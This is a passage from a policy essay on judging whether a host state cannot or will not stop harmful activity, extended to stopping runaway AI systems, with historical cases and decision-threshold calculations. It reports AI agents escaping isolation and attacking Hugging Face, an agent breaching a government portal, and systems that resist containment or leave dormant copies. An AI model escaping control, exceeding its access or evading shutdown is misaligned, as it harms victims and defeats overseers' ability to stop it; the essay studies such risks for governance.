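A state's most informative answers are refusing the easiest request and agreeing to the hardest. A sheltering state that understands this will answer the first few requests promptly, then slow down when a request threatens the people it protects. An incapable state may stop at the same point because it has run out of means. The outside government can then supply the missing equipment or staff and see whether the work resumes.

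Penalties can also rise in steps. Byman would begin with symbolic economic measures that embarrass a passive sponsor, and impose serious sanctions only if those failed. This suits a series of requests, since one unanswered message is a poor reason for sanctions. But a series takes time, and an outside government with only hours available would have to send all six requests at once and could not adjust the later ones based on earlier answers.

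### Leaks after a confidential notice

A request may reveal what the outside government knows. If it includes server addresses and those servers promptly vanish, someone in the host state may have warned the owners. The former FBI official Milan Patel described something similar in Russia, where suspects disappeared after the Americans named them.

Criminals also move their servers for other reasons, so a disappearance is weak evidence without a comparison. Suppose investigators know of 20 similar servers and report only ten, chosen at random. Within two days, seven of the reported servers and two of the others go offline. If the notice had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction only about 3.5% of the time. The notice probably alerted the criminals, but not necessarily through a corrupt official. An honest but careless policeman might have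 telephoned the company that rented out the servers.

The outside government can narrow down the source of a leak by giving each agency different server addresses. If only the servers reported to the interior ministry vanish, the leak is probably there. But even a confirmed leak does not show that the country's leaders approved of it. In Perm, one FSB officer took money from a gang for years, apparently without instructions from Moscow.

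A better test is to tell the leaders privately which office seems to be leaking, then send another notice through people they choose. Leaders who want the activity stopped should welcome the warning. If the second notice also leaks, it becomes harder to blame a few corrupt subordinates.

The drawback is that investigators may lose a suspect every time information leaks. They should start with information whose leak would do little harm, although this weakens the test, because a corrupt official may not bother to pass on a warning about a minor server. During an attack, any leak may be too harmful for the victim to risk, which is why Deeks would let the victim skip the request if it expects the host state to tip off the attackers.

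### Cyclone Nargis

Fear can make a government refuse help even when it gains nothing from the harm. Cyclone Nargis struck southern Myanmar on 2 and 3 May 2008 and killed about 140,000 people. The ruling generals had nothing to gain from the cyclone, so they must have had other reasons for refusing help.

On 6 May the government agreed to accept foreign aid, but only if it controlled the distribution. It was also selective about who could bring it. According to Human Rights Watch's *I Want to Help My Own People* (2010), the government let in medical teams from Singapore and invited doctors and nurses from five neighbouring countries, while American disaster specialists waited for weeks in Bangkok for permission to enter. American transport planes could land in Rangoon, but the government would not let American helicopters carry supplies to the flooded delta.

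The American admiral Timothy Keating tried to make his offer easy to accept. His crews would arrive each dawn and leave each evening, bring everything they needed, and take Burmese soldiers or civilians on the flights if the government wished. They would go home as soon as it told them to. The officials he met replied that only the highest level of government could approve this. The USS *Essex* and its support ships left on 4 June after 15 failed attempts to get permission to land supplies.

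Part of the explanation is that the generals thought the United States might invade. Selth (2008), in *Burma and the Threat of Invasion*, traces this fear to 1988, when the army crushed a pro-democracy uprising. During the Gulf War of 1990–91, the regime placed anti-aircraft guns around Rangoon. Selth believes an invasion was never likely, but that the fear was real and foreign governments' response to the cyclone made it worse. American, British and French warships gathered off the coast, and on 7 May the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, proposed a UN resolution to impose the delivery of aid. These actions put more pressure on the generals but also made them more afraid.

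The generals were also worried about their authority. DVB's *Paranoia, egotism fueled Nargis death toll* describes leaked American diplomatic cables, which report that the junta's leader, Than Shwe, did not want the army to be seen as needing help. They also report that local officials, who had little money, lost influence to foreign aid groups once those groups had entered the delta. The diplomats were relaying what others told them, but Kurlantzick (2008) made a similar argument at the time in *Destructive Power*, that refusing help made sense for the regime because foreign relief workers would bring information and contact with the outside world.

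The government did not use all the means it had. Selth thinks that only the army had the manpower and organisation to respond quickly, yet it contributed little for several days. According to one of the leaked cables, a senior general refused to send a large rescue force that was ready to go. The generals evidently cared more about keeping control than saving lives. An outside government that knew only of their refusals of help might have wrongly inferred that they could manage alone.

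The deadlock eased when the form of the help changed. About three weeks after the storm, Than Shwe met the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, and agreed to admit aid workers of any nationality. The Washington Times (2008) reported that he would also accept aid delivered by civilian ships and small boats, but still not by military ships. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), to which Myanmar belongs, then coordinated the relief with the UN and the government. Aid flowed more freely, though PBS (2008) reported in early June that some survivors had received nothing from the government, which was still refusing foreign military helicopters.

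After a refusal, an outside government could therefore repeat the offer through a helper that the host state fears less. If a government rejects American investigators but admits equally capable ones from a neutral country, it was probably afraid of the Americans. If it rejects everyone, including its own allies, or admits only people who will leave the offenders alone, it is more likely to be sheltering them. However, the generals took about three weeks to accept a broad relief effort, and the victim of a continuing attack may not have that long.

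Under the UN's guiding principles on people displaced within their own country, a government may not arbitrarily withhold consent to relief, particularly when it is unable or unwilling to provide the help itself. This rule did not get the helicopters into the delta in May 2008.

### Accepting help and stalling

A state's acceptance of help can also mislead. *Security Aid and the Counterterrorism Racket* (Boutton 2015) describes how American aid to Yemen surged after the bombing of the warship USS *Cole* there in 2000, and American money and training created a new paramilitary force. Yet members of Yemen's leading counterterrorism service later apparently helped 23 jihadists escape from prison. Yemen's acceptance of the help had revealed little about how its security services would use it.

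Bapat set out one reason for stalling in his 2011 model of American military aid. In each round of the game, the United States first decides how much aid to give a state where a terrorist group operates. The host government then attacks the group, only defends itself, or negotiates. Aid improves the government's chances in a fight, but it stops if the group ceases to exist. A host government that values the money therefore has little reason to eliminate the group.

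Suppose, with invented figures, that a government receives $100 million a year in military aid to fight a terrorist group that causes it $60 million a year in damage. Destroying the group would end both the aid and the damage, leaving the government $40 million a year worse off. The government could therefore prefer a small, permanent insurgency without sympathising with the terrorists. An offer of open-ended aid can make an honest host state behave like one that shelters the group, which makes the host state's intentions harder for an outside government to judge.

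In Bapat's model, aid also discourages the host government from making a deal with the terrorist group. The United States may want to prevent such a deal because it could bring the group into power or change policies that suit Washington. Bapat concludes that aid fails to disarm the group but can keep it out of power. A donor may therefore have good reason to keep paying a government it knows is stalling, so continued aid does not show that the donor believes the government's excuses.

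Bapat tested the model on data from 1997 to 2006 and estimated that American military aid lengthened terrorist groups' survival by 59%. Kim, Li and Sandler (2021), in *Resident Terrorist Groups, Military Aid, and Moral Hazard*, repeated the analysis with more groups, more years and three more donors. They compared a typical group in a country that received an average amount of aid with one in a country that received none. They also calculated the effect using the groups' actual average lifespans.

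| Donor | Longer survival, typical group | Longer survival, using actual lifespans |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 34.5% | 91.7% |
| Britain | 30.1% | 83.4% |
| France | 34.3% | 109.8% |
| Germany | 128.1% | 61.8% |

The estimates all point in the same direction, but their sizes differ so much between the two methods that no single figure is very reliable. The sample is also small, with only 69 groups collapsing between 1990 and 2013. Causation may also run the other way, since groups that are hard to defeat attract more aid. Kim and colleagues tried to address this by using changes in each donor's total government spending, which affect how much aid it can give but should not affect terrorists abroad. But a donor's total spending in a given year is the same for every country it helps, so it cannot explain why one host state received more aid than another.

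Aid from several donors reduced the problem but did not remove it. Kim and colleagues suggest that other donors often have different aims, so the host state need not fear losing all its aid when one group disappears.

Other incentives can produce the same behaviour. *US Foreign Aid, Interstate Rivalry, and Incentives for Counterterrorism Cooperation* argues that a host state with a hostile neighbour will spend American aid on arming against that neighbour, and so has a reason to let the terrorists remain to keep the aid coming. Pakistan, as India's rival, seems to fit. In Brekhov's *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (2026), however, which models a long relationship between two countries with conflicting interests, even an efficient arrangement allows the recipient to divert some of the aid. If he is right, missing money is weaker evidence of bad faith than it looks, and the outside government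 should pay more attention to whether the agreed work gets done.

### Paying for results

An outside government could instead pay the host state when it produces a result, such as closing a compound or disconnecting a server. This reverses the incentive to delay, provided that the reward is large enough. In the invented example, success costs the host government $40 million a year. If it expects the aid to last another five years, the reward must exceed

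$$5 \times (100 - 60) = 200 \text{ million dollars}$$

plus the cost of the operation. Alternatively, the donor could promise to continue the aid for five years after the group has gone. The host government would have to believe the promise, and donors tend to lose interest in a problem once someone has solved it.

Formal commitments may help a little. Pascoe (2026) finds in *Foreign aid and transnational terrorism* that states that ratify UN counterterrorism conventions receive more foreign aid, and that the aid works better against terrorism. He argues that donors informally enforce the treaties through their aid. But governments that already meant to fight terrorism may also be readier to ratify, so the treaty may not be what makes the aid effective.

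Payment for results creates opportunities for fraud. A government that earns money for each compound it closes may let new ones open, or count a rented flat as a compound. The payment should depend on something the outside government can check and the host state cannot easily produce on demand, such as a named site staying closed for a year, though the gang may still move to a nearby site.

Poor states may be unable to pay for an operation in advance. The outside government could lend them technicians and equipment, and withhold the larger payment until the work is finished. It could also let the host state choose between this arrangement and a modest yearly grant that isn't tied to a target. A state that wants the activity gone should usually prefer the technicians and the reward, while one that is stalling should prefer the grant. But a poor government that doubts whether the foreigners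 will succeed, or will ever pay, might also choose the grant.

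## What can be established in the first hours of an AI emergency

To stop a running AI system, someone has to find the machines it runs on, have the legal authority to give its operator orders, get into the site, and cut the electricity, the network connection or the users' access. A host state that cannot stop the system must lack at least one of these four things, and an outside government should first ask which one.

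Writers on AI emergencies have paid little attention to whether outsiders should believe a state that says it cannot act. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), for example, offers a plan for containing AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, but it leaves out detection, verification and geopolitics, except to note that a global response will need either coordination or violations of other countries' sovereignty. Any view about which states could genuinely lack each of the four requirements is therefore an inference from the technical literature and from how governments have dealt with hackers and scam compounds.

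### What a state needs to stop an AI system

Finding the machines is easier in principle than in practice. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists the measures governments would need for a halt and grades the technology for each. Tracking shipments of AI chips and inspecting data centres both get a "high", which means that no technical hurdle remains. Chips that report their own location get a "low", which means that not even a working prototype exists. The grades are preliminary and don't cover whether any government has adopted the technology.

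A state that never kept a register of AI chips could honestly not know where they all are, especially if smugglers brought some in. It is much harder to believe that a state doesn't know where a large data centre is, because the site may use as much electricity as a town, and the power company knows its address even if no ministry does.

A state's claim that it has no legal power to act is true more often than one might expect. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined forty laws and other instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. It found binding requirements about stopping an AI system in only seven of them, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system could restart.

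But a government can often find another power to use. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to suspend all foreigners' access to its two most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. According to an Axios headline cited by Perez, the company had 90 minutes. The United States had no law on stopping AI systems, so the government used export controls. It published neither the order nor its legal basis. The same month it asked OpenAI, another American company, to delay a new model. OpenAI complied under protest, although the request rested only on voluntary agreements.

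These cases suggest that the lack of an AI law is a weak excuse where a government has wide powers over trade, utilities or national security. The excuse is stronger in a country whose courts require a specific statute. Even there, an honest government would probably ask the operator to stop voluntarily and go before a judge the same day.

To get into the site, a state must control both the territory and whoever runs the building. Myanmar's army only partly controls the territory around Shwe Kokko. If the site belongs to the army or an intelligence service, the ordinary police may be right that they cannot enter, but the country's leaders could presumably order it to let them in.

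The last step, cutting off the system, can take more than switching off the power. Large data centres have batteries and generators, so they may keep running for hours or days without the public supply. Cutting the network connection isolates the system but leaves it running, and a determined operator may find another link, as the scam compounds did when Thailand cut their cables. The operator can close accounts and withdraw access, as Anthropic did, but only if it is willing and still controls the system.

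A host state may also be able to stop the system but be unwilling to accept the consequences. The most drastic measures in Gruetzemacher's plan include shutting down power infrastructure, and he warns that this could affect life-support equipment. A minister who says "we cannot" may mean that patients would die if he did. An outside government should ask what harm he expects, because help can reduce it, and hospital generators are easier to send than a new police force.

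Some delays are due to caution. Perez contrasts an escalator, which anyone can stop by pressing a button, with a process plant, which staff must shut down in sequence. An AI system that runs industrial equipment may be more like the plant.

### One large data centre with a known operator

A state's claim that it cannot act is hardest to believe when the system runs in one large building with a known operator. The host state knows where to go and which company to give orders to, and staff on site know where the switches are. Barnett and colleagues rate data-centre controls, such as remote shut-off switches for the chips, as "high". Even a small country with no AI specialists can send police to the building and connect them by telephone to foreign engineers.

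The most useful question is whether anyone has gone to the site. If nobody has after several hours, the host state needs a specific reason, such as an armed group holding the district or fear that the system would retaliate. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental loss of control, which should end when someone breaks the connection, from adversarial loss of control, in which the system resists containment. A government facing the adversarial kind could reasonably hesitate before a half-prepared raid, but it should then be willing to explain the danger and ask for advice.

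The host state may also not believe that there is an emergency, a possibility that the ransomware and scam cases raised less sharply. When the US government ordered the June suspension, it cited a method of getting round the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. If an American company and its own government could disagree about this, so could two rival governments. A host state that sincerely doubts the warning is not sheltering anything. The outside government can address this doubt quickly by sending its evidence with the first message. If the host state still does nothing, the outside government can ask what it finds unconvincing.

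### Rented machines controlled by a foreign company

Suppose a company rents computers in a foreign country, in a building owned by a local firm, and runs an AI system on them. The host state can send police to the building, but the local firm may not know what its customers are running, and the people who do know are abroad. The company's home state can give the company orders but cannot enter the building. Each government could honestly say that it cannot stop the system alone.

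According to Perez, the usual difficulty with AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) is that many actors share control of them, so stopping the activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere. A customer who loses access to one data centre may be able to continue from another country within minutes.

An outside government should therefore send its request to both states at once, asking each only for what it controls. The host state can order the data center operator to suspend one customer's account and preserve the records, while the home state can order the company to stop everywhere. Washington's June order, for example, ended access to two models around the world.

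If the landlord cannot tell which machines belong to the customer, the host state may have to disconnect the whole building, which could take down a bank or a hospital's records. Its reluctance to act is then understandable for some hours, but harder to excuse once the company or its home state has supplied the account number. A host state that still refuses to suspend that account is much like a government that will not cut one power line to a scam compound.

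### Copies on many small computers

Even a strong and willing state could fail if copies of the system had spread across thousands of ordinary computers. Barnett and colleagues give monitoring or restricting consumer machines a "low" rating, and think that controlling powerful models could become impossible once they spread. Gruetzemacher adds that a contained system might have left dormant copies on scattered devices and could restart when the authorities relax. A host state could then report in good faith that it had contained the system and be wrong.

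A calculation with invented numbers shows how demanding a complete clean-up would be. If there are 1,000 copies, and the authorities have a 99.9% chance of removing each one, the chance that they remove them all is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$$

so at least one copy would probably survive a nearly perfect effort. This assumes that each removal succeeds or fails independently. If one flaw in the clean-up tool affects every machine, the authorities may miss hundreds of copies at once.

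Surviving copies are therefore very weak evidence of bad faith. The host state's effort is better evidence, and much of it should be visible from outside. Even a state with little capacity can tell internet providers to block the addresses that the copies use to communicate, publish a description of the software so that owners can check their own machines, and pass on lists of infected computers abroad. The comparison used for Russian cybercrime also applies. If a government cleans the machines attacking its own banks but leaves the ones attacking foreigners, it is probably unwilling to act rather than unable.

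This setting is partly hypothetical. Barnett and colleagues hope consumer computers could stay outside any monitoring scheme. They think these computers would matter only if sufficiently advanced models had already spread or if dangerous work needed very little computing power.

### Two incidents in which ignorance was probably honest

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate and broke out to the open internet. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Perez writes that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July and the discovery to 20 July, so the delay from the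 attack itself was at least a week.

For about a week, the company running the agents did not know they had carried out the attack. Its government could hardly have known either. If the victim had been a foreign ministry and had asked Washington on 14 July who was behind the attack, "we do not know" would very likely have been true, even from one of the most capable states in the world.

In the second incident, the victim was a government. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The agent belonged to a company in a friendly country, and nothing suggests that the American government wanted the breach or knew of it at the time.

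A state's plea of ignorance seems to deserve more belief in the first days of an AI incident than it did in the Corfu Channel case, where look-outs were posted above the water. With AI agents there is no ship to see, and the operator may see a test that appears normal. But a government that knows nothing can still try to find out. Few companies run models of this kind, so it could telephone each one within an hour or two and ask it to search its records for the victim's addresses. The host state should be able to say whom it called and when, even if the calls produced nothing.

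Perez offers some wider evidence that inability is common. He had two language models from different companies code some 1,400 incidents of harm from AI systems, and kept 1,213. In roughly 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible but did not happen, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents. These results depend on the models' judgement, and the study was not designed to test what governments say about themselves. They do suggest that a host state's claim to lack the technical means is more plausible for an agent than for a chatbot that gives dangerous advice.

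### What each hour can add

A state's silence after a warning is weak evidence at first that it is sheltering rather than incapable, but stronger evidence later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after an hour 60 of every 100 incapable states and 70 of every 100 sheltering ones have not sent a useful answer. An outside government that started at even odds would then put the probability that a silent state is sheltering at only 54%. If 10 of the incapable states and 50 of the sheltering ones are still silent after a day, the probability rises to 83%.

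Other kinds of evidence also take different amounts of time to become available. No study has tested these signs on an AI emergency, so every entry in the table is an inference from how data centres and governments work.

| Time | Evidence | Who can obtain it | Which explanation it favours | How someone could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | Reply from a named contact | Any government that has the number | A specific obstacle and a request for help favour incapacity; a vague answer fits both | An official can send a prompt, detailed and false reply |
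| First hour | Network traffic | Victims, internet carriers, security firms | Traffic that stops on request shows capacity; traffic that continues fits both | The operator can send it through another country |
| First day | Power use | The power company and the host state; outsiders see only heat | Full load after a reported shutdown favours sheltering | The site can switch to its own generators |
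| First day | Satellite images | Many governments, and customers of commercial firms | Police or engineers at the site favour incapacity; an empty road during a reported raid favours sheltering | Officials can park vehicles outside and do nothing |
| First day, with luck | Intercepted orders | A few states with strong intelligence services | An order to protect the site favours sheltering; confused calls between ministries favour incapacity | Officials who expect listeners can stage a conversation |
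| First week | Operator records | The operator, the host state, the company's home state | Failed attempts to stop the system favour incapacity; an instruction to keep it running favours sheltering | Staff can alter or delete logs |
| First week | Inspection | Only people the host state admits | Broken or missing controls favour incapacity; working controls that nobody used favour sheltering | The operator can move or wipe machines before the visit |

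Operator records come late in the table because they were slow to yield answers after the July attack. OpenAI had every reason to read its own logs correctly and still needed about a week to find the link between its agents and Hugging Face. A hostile or frightened operator would take longer. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, did not publish their account of what the agents had done until 26 August.

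The fastest test is still a narrow request with a deadline and a result that the outside government can see in network traffic. But traffic alone can mislead. If the agents disappear from one country and reappear in another ten minutes later, the first state may have done what it was asked, and the operator may have moved the work.

Power use helps to show whether a data centre has shut down, because nearly all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat, which the cooling system has to remove. If a data centre normally draws 100 megawatts and still draws 95 after its government has announced a shutdown, it is still running something, though this may be harmless work for other customers. Outsiders also need to know the normal figure, and few will have it unless someone recorded it before the emergency.

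Intercepts can be the strongest evidence on the list, but they can also be the most dangerous to rely on alone. A recording of a minister telling a general to leave the site running shows that the state is unwilling to act, if the recording is real and the minister meant it. But other governments will ask to hear the recording, and the intelligence service will not want to reveal how it was obtained. An official may also be repeating a rumour, as the Conti hackers may have done when they boasted of their contacts.

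Most governments could obtain only the evidence from the first hour. A small state whose hospitals are under attack would have to get satellite images and intercepts from an ally, which may have its own dispute with the host state.

The signs are more convincing when they come from different sources. An official can easily give a false reply, but to make the lie consistent he would also have to arrange the traffic, the heat and the vehicles at the gate within the same few hours. A government that planned the deception in advance could do this, but one that is improvising will probably get something wrong.

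### What governments must arrange beforehand

Much of this evidence is useful only if governments have prepared for it, and most of the preparation is cheap compared with a police force or an army.

Each government should start by naming an office where someone answers the phone, even at night. It should give that office a translator and let it telephone the operators of large AI systems without asking a minister first. In the July attack, a company had the missing information, so a foreign ministry contact who could not reach companies would have been of little use.

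Governments should also declare who may order a shutdown. Existing laws tend to require a means of stopping an AI system without saying who decides to use it. The EU's AI Act says people must be able to interrupt high-risk systems through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", and Korean law provides for an "emergency shutdown" of some services. Perez complains that such requirements rarely specify who may stop the system, when, or what counts as a safe state. He proposes a duty to keep a working means of stopping at every site where someone could halt an agent, emergency authority over the infrastructure the agent runs on, and supervisors' access to the evidence.

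A host state that has told other governments which official can order a data centre to disconnect, and under which law, can't later claim that nobody has the authority. If a state refuses for years to make such a declaration, which needs only a decision, and then says it has no legal power to act, its inability looks more like a choice.

Officials who have the authority and the means to stop an AI emergency may still fail to act. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes, people walked past without pressing the marked stop button beside him. He died ten days later. Perez uses the case to show that even the simplest stop can fail when everyone present is allowed to use it. Officials in an AI emergency would face a far less obvious danger, and wrongly shutting down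 a large company might end their careers. Drills would make them less likely to freeze.

Drills would also give outsiders a baseline for judging the response to a real emergency. If a host state disconnected a test machine within an hour in each of four drills, but took two days to disconnect a dangerous one, an outside government would have good reason to ask what was different. A state that planned to claim it could not act might perform badly in drills on purpose. But outsiders should respond to a poor result by offering training, and a refusal would suggest that the state was unwilling to act.

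Gruetzemacher would go further for accidental loss of control and use automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt stock markets or shut down nuclear reactors. He thinks governments could install them now with fairly little political difficulty. An automatic stop would make the host state's intentions matter less, since no official would have to decide anything in the first hour. It would not help much against a system that works to avoid it or a government that has switched it off.

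Consent to outside help is the hardest thing to arrange during a crisis, so it may be the most valuable thing to arrange in advance. The ship-boarding agreements that Deeks describes are one model. A host state could agree beforehand to let named engineers from a country it trusts advise its police by video, inspect a site within two days, or isolate a particular network if its own staff do not respond. After Cyclone Nargis, Myanmar took about three weeks to accept help in a form its generals could tolerate. A government that had already agreed on the form of help might only need to confirm it.

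Honest governments have a reason to resist registering their data centres, with their normal power use and network connections, because the register would also be a list of targets. One of the plans that Barnett and colleagues assess relies on states deterring each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. A country that fears sabotage will not willingly publish where its data centres are. It might still give sealed records to a neutral body that would open them only in an emergency, but it is unclear whether rivals would trust such a body.

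### The US–China incident channel

The most important attempt to build such a contact is between the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, and it has moved slowly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency line in 2023. When delegations met in Switzerland the next year, the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and turned the discussion to American export controls. In November 2024, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The idea of an emergency line came up again in May 2026, after Anthropic's powerful Mythos model alarmed both governments.

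China and the United States held a first dialogue on AI in September under their arrangements for trade talks, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced on 25 September that the two countries had agreed to set up a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sides' statements. The American statement refers to "super intelligence" incidents, using the term Trump prefers, and the Chinese statement refers to AI incidents. This difference probably matters less than the fact that neither passage specifies which events would count.

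Two months later there was still no public sign that the channel was working. On 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the countries "are establishing" it, as paraphrased in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next round of the AI dialogue was set for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

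Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments must then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country could be one trigger. The governments would probably also need technical staff.

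Domestic reporting is the part most relevant to a claim of inability. Without it, the official who answers the phone in Washington or Beijing may know no more than the caller, as would probably have happened in the week after the attack on Hugging Face. Reports from companies would let a government answer within an hour, and a false answer would contradict a record that a company had already filed.

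A working channel would still carry only what each side chose to say. It would help China tell the United States that it had lost control of a system and was trying to stop it, but American officials would then have to decide whether to believe that China was trying. Nothing announced so far includes inspections, shared measurements or consent to outside help. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can support.

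Regular use of the line between the two governments could make its messages easier to judge. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the governments need a habit of talking before a crisis. If one government has reported a dozen minor incidents and the other has confirmed most of them, the thirteenth report deserves some trust. Each side would also know how quickly the other normally replies, and could recognise six hours of silence as unusual.

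## Deciding before the evidence is complete

An outside government that is still unsure after several hours must either keep waiting or coerce the host state with sanctions, threats or force. It may err by coercing a state that cannot act, or by waiting for one that is sheltering the people responsible.

If $P$ is the probability of sheltering, $C_1$ the cost of coercing an unable state and $C_2$ the cost of waiting on a sheltering one, coercion has the lower expected cost only when

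$$P > \frac{C_1}{C_1 + C_2}$$

If coercing an unable state is as bad as waiting on a sheltering one, coercion is justified once the probability that the state is sheltering exceeds 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%. The 94% threshold in the sanctions model follows from the same rule.

Legal theorists have applied decision theory to criminal trials since the late 1960s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, a jury should convict only when it is at least 91% sure. But following this rule does not guarantee ten false acquittals for every false conviction, because that ratio also depends on how many defendants are guilty and how good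 the evidence is.

The harm caused by waiting is easy to overstate. It should include only harm that coercion would prevent, so if sanctions would take a month to have any effect, the harm done in that month does not count. The harm caused by coercing a state that cannot act should include possible retaliation and the loss of a government that might have helped.

### A threshold that falls by the hour

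Suppose an AI system in a foreign data centre is disabling hospital computers in the outside government's country. All the numbers in this example are invented. The outside government starts with a 25% probability that the host state is sheltering the system's operator, which is odds of 1 to 3. After two hours it learns that nobody has gone to the site, which it considers three times as likely if the state is sheltering the operator as if it is unable to act. After three hours the host state turns down an offer of engineers, which it considers twice as likely. The odds become

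$$\frac{1}{3} \times 3 \times 2 = \frac{2}{1}$$

or 67%.

Coercing an unable state would do 60 units of harm. Waiting on a sheltering state would allow the harm still to come that coercion could prevent. That harm is 10 units after the first hour and rises by 5 every hour, because the system is reaching more hospitals.

| Hour | New information | Probability of sheltering | Cost of waiting | Threshold | Coerce? |
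|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 25% | 10 | 86% | No |
| 2 | Nobody has gone to the site | 50% | 15 | 80% | No |
| 3 | The host state refuses engineers | 67% | 20 | 75% | No |
| 6 | None | 67% | 35 | 63% | Yes |
| 12 | None | 67% | 65 | 48% | Yes |

The outside government learns nothing between the third and sixth hours, yet under the rule it should switch from waiting to coercion. After 36 hours the threshold would be below 25%, so the government's initial suspicion would have been enough to justify coercion without any evidence.

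Acting on weaker evidence is reasonable when more is at stake, just as people leave a building when they smell smoke. But how far the threshold for acting falls depends entirely on the forecast of harm, which may be the least reliable number in a crisis. If frightened officials estimate the harm from waiting at 6,000, the threshold drops to 1%, and almost any suspicion would justify coercion.

The alarm may also be false, for example if a faulty software update caused the hospital computers to fail. In that case coercion still carries a loss of 60, while waiting carries none. If there is only a 50% chance that the alarm is real, the probability that it is real and the host state is also sheltering the operator is half of 67%, or 33%. The rule would then favour coercion only after about 23 hours, instead of five.

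A false alarm also weakens the evidence against the host state, because a government that has looked into the alarm and found nothing would have no reason to send police to the site or admit foreign engineers. The outside government should therefore check whether the alarm is real separately from whether the host state is acting in good faith, ideally with a source that did not raise the alarm. Someone who wanted to start a conflict between the two countries might have faked it.

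The rule also ignores evidence that might arrive in the next hour. If a neutral engineer will reach the site at seven o'clock, it may be worth waiting for her report even though the threshold was passed at six.

### Lebanon in 2006

On 12 July 2006 Hizballah attacked across the border from Lebanon and captured two Israeli soldiers. According to a United Nations record, the Lebanese cabinet said it had not known about the attack, was not responsible for it and did not endorse it. Israel's cabinet said it held "the sovereign government of Lebanon" responsible for the attack and for the soldiers' safe return, as quoted in *Israel promises 'severe response' to Hizbullah* (The Irish Times). The Israeli cabinet also promised to punish the attackers and prevent further attacks.

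Lebanon's claim of weakness was believable, since its army was still too weak to clamp down on Hizballah two years later. But Israel held the Lebanese government responsible because the attack had come from Lebanese territory, regardless of what the government could do. This standard was stricter than the one in the Corfu Channel case.

An Israeli commission headed by the judge Eliyahu Winograd later examined the decision. In its interim findings, published by Israel National News, it said Prime Minister Ehud Olmert had made up his mind hastily and without a detailed military plan. The cabinet authorised a major strike that same evening. The strike's goals were vague enough for ministers with contradictory views to support them. The government did not consider continuing its policy of containment, or combining diplomacy with limited strikes, or preparing its forces without using them immediately,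 any of which would have left it more options.

The fighting lasted until 14 August. Lebanese authorities counted 1,191 dead and 4,409 injured, and more than 900,000 people fled their homes, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Commission of Inquiry on Lebanon* (2006). The Lebanese government also reported damage to 109 bridges and 137 roads. Hizballah fired rockets at northern Israel throughout the war. The Winograd Commission's final report (2008) called the war "a serious missed opportunity" that had ended without a clear Israeli victory, but described one diplomatic achievement, UN Security Council Resolution 1701, which called for an end to the fighting.

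Hizballah remained armed. On 2 March 2026, after American and Israeli attacks on Iran, it fired at Israel and a new war began. By late June, 4,230 people had been killed in Lebanon, according to Lebanese government figures in Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

Some of the harm in the 2006 war would have occurred even if Israel had not held Lebanon responsible. Most of the fighting was between Israel and Hizballah, and Israel could have fought Hizballah without blaming the Lebanese government. Israel justified its attacks on infrastructure by saying that Hizballah might use it. Still, pressure on the government had little chance of success, because the government did not hold the captured soldiers and could not disarm Hizballah, which did. When coercion would prevent little harm, waiting does little harm and the threshold for using coercion is high, even if some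 officials in the host state sympathise with the attackers.

The commission warned against judging such decisions with hindsight. But it thought a careful study before the war would have shown that a strike would bring rocket fire on northern Israel, and that only a long ground operation could stop it.

### The Abbottabad raid

In May 2011 American forces flew into Pakistan without its permission and killed Osama bin Laden in Abbottabad, where he had been living near a military academy about 50 kilometres from the capital. In TIME's *CIA Chief*, Leon Panetta, then CIA director, said that the United States had considered working with Pakistan but decided against it because the Pakistanis "might alert the targets". Rediff (2011) reported that the United States told Pakistan about the raid only after American forces had left Pakistani airspace.

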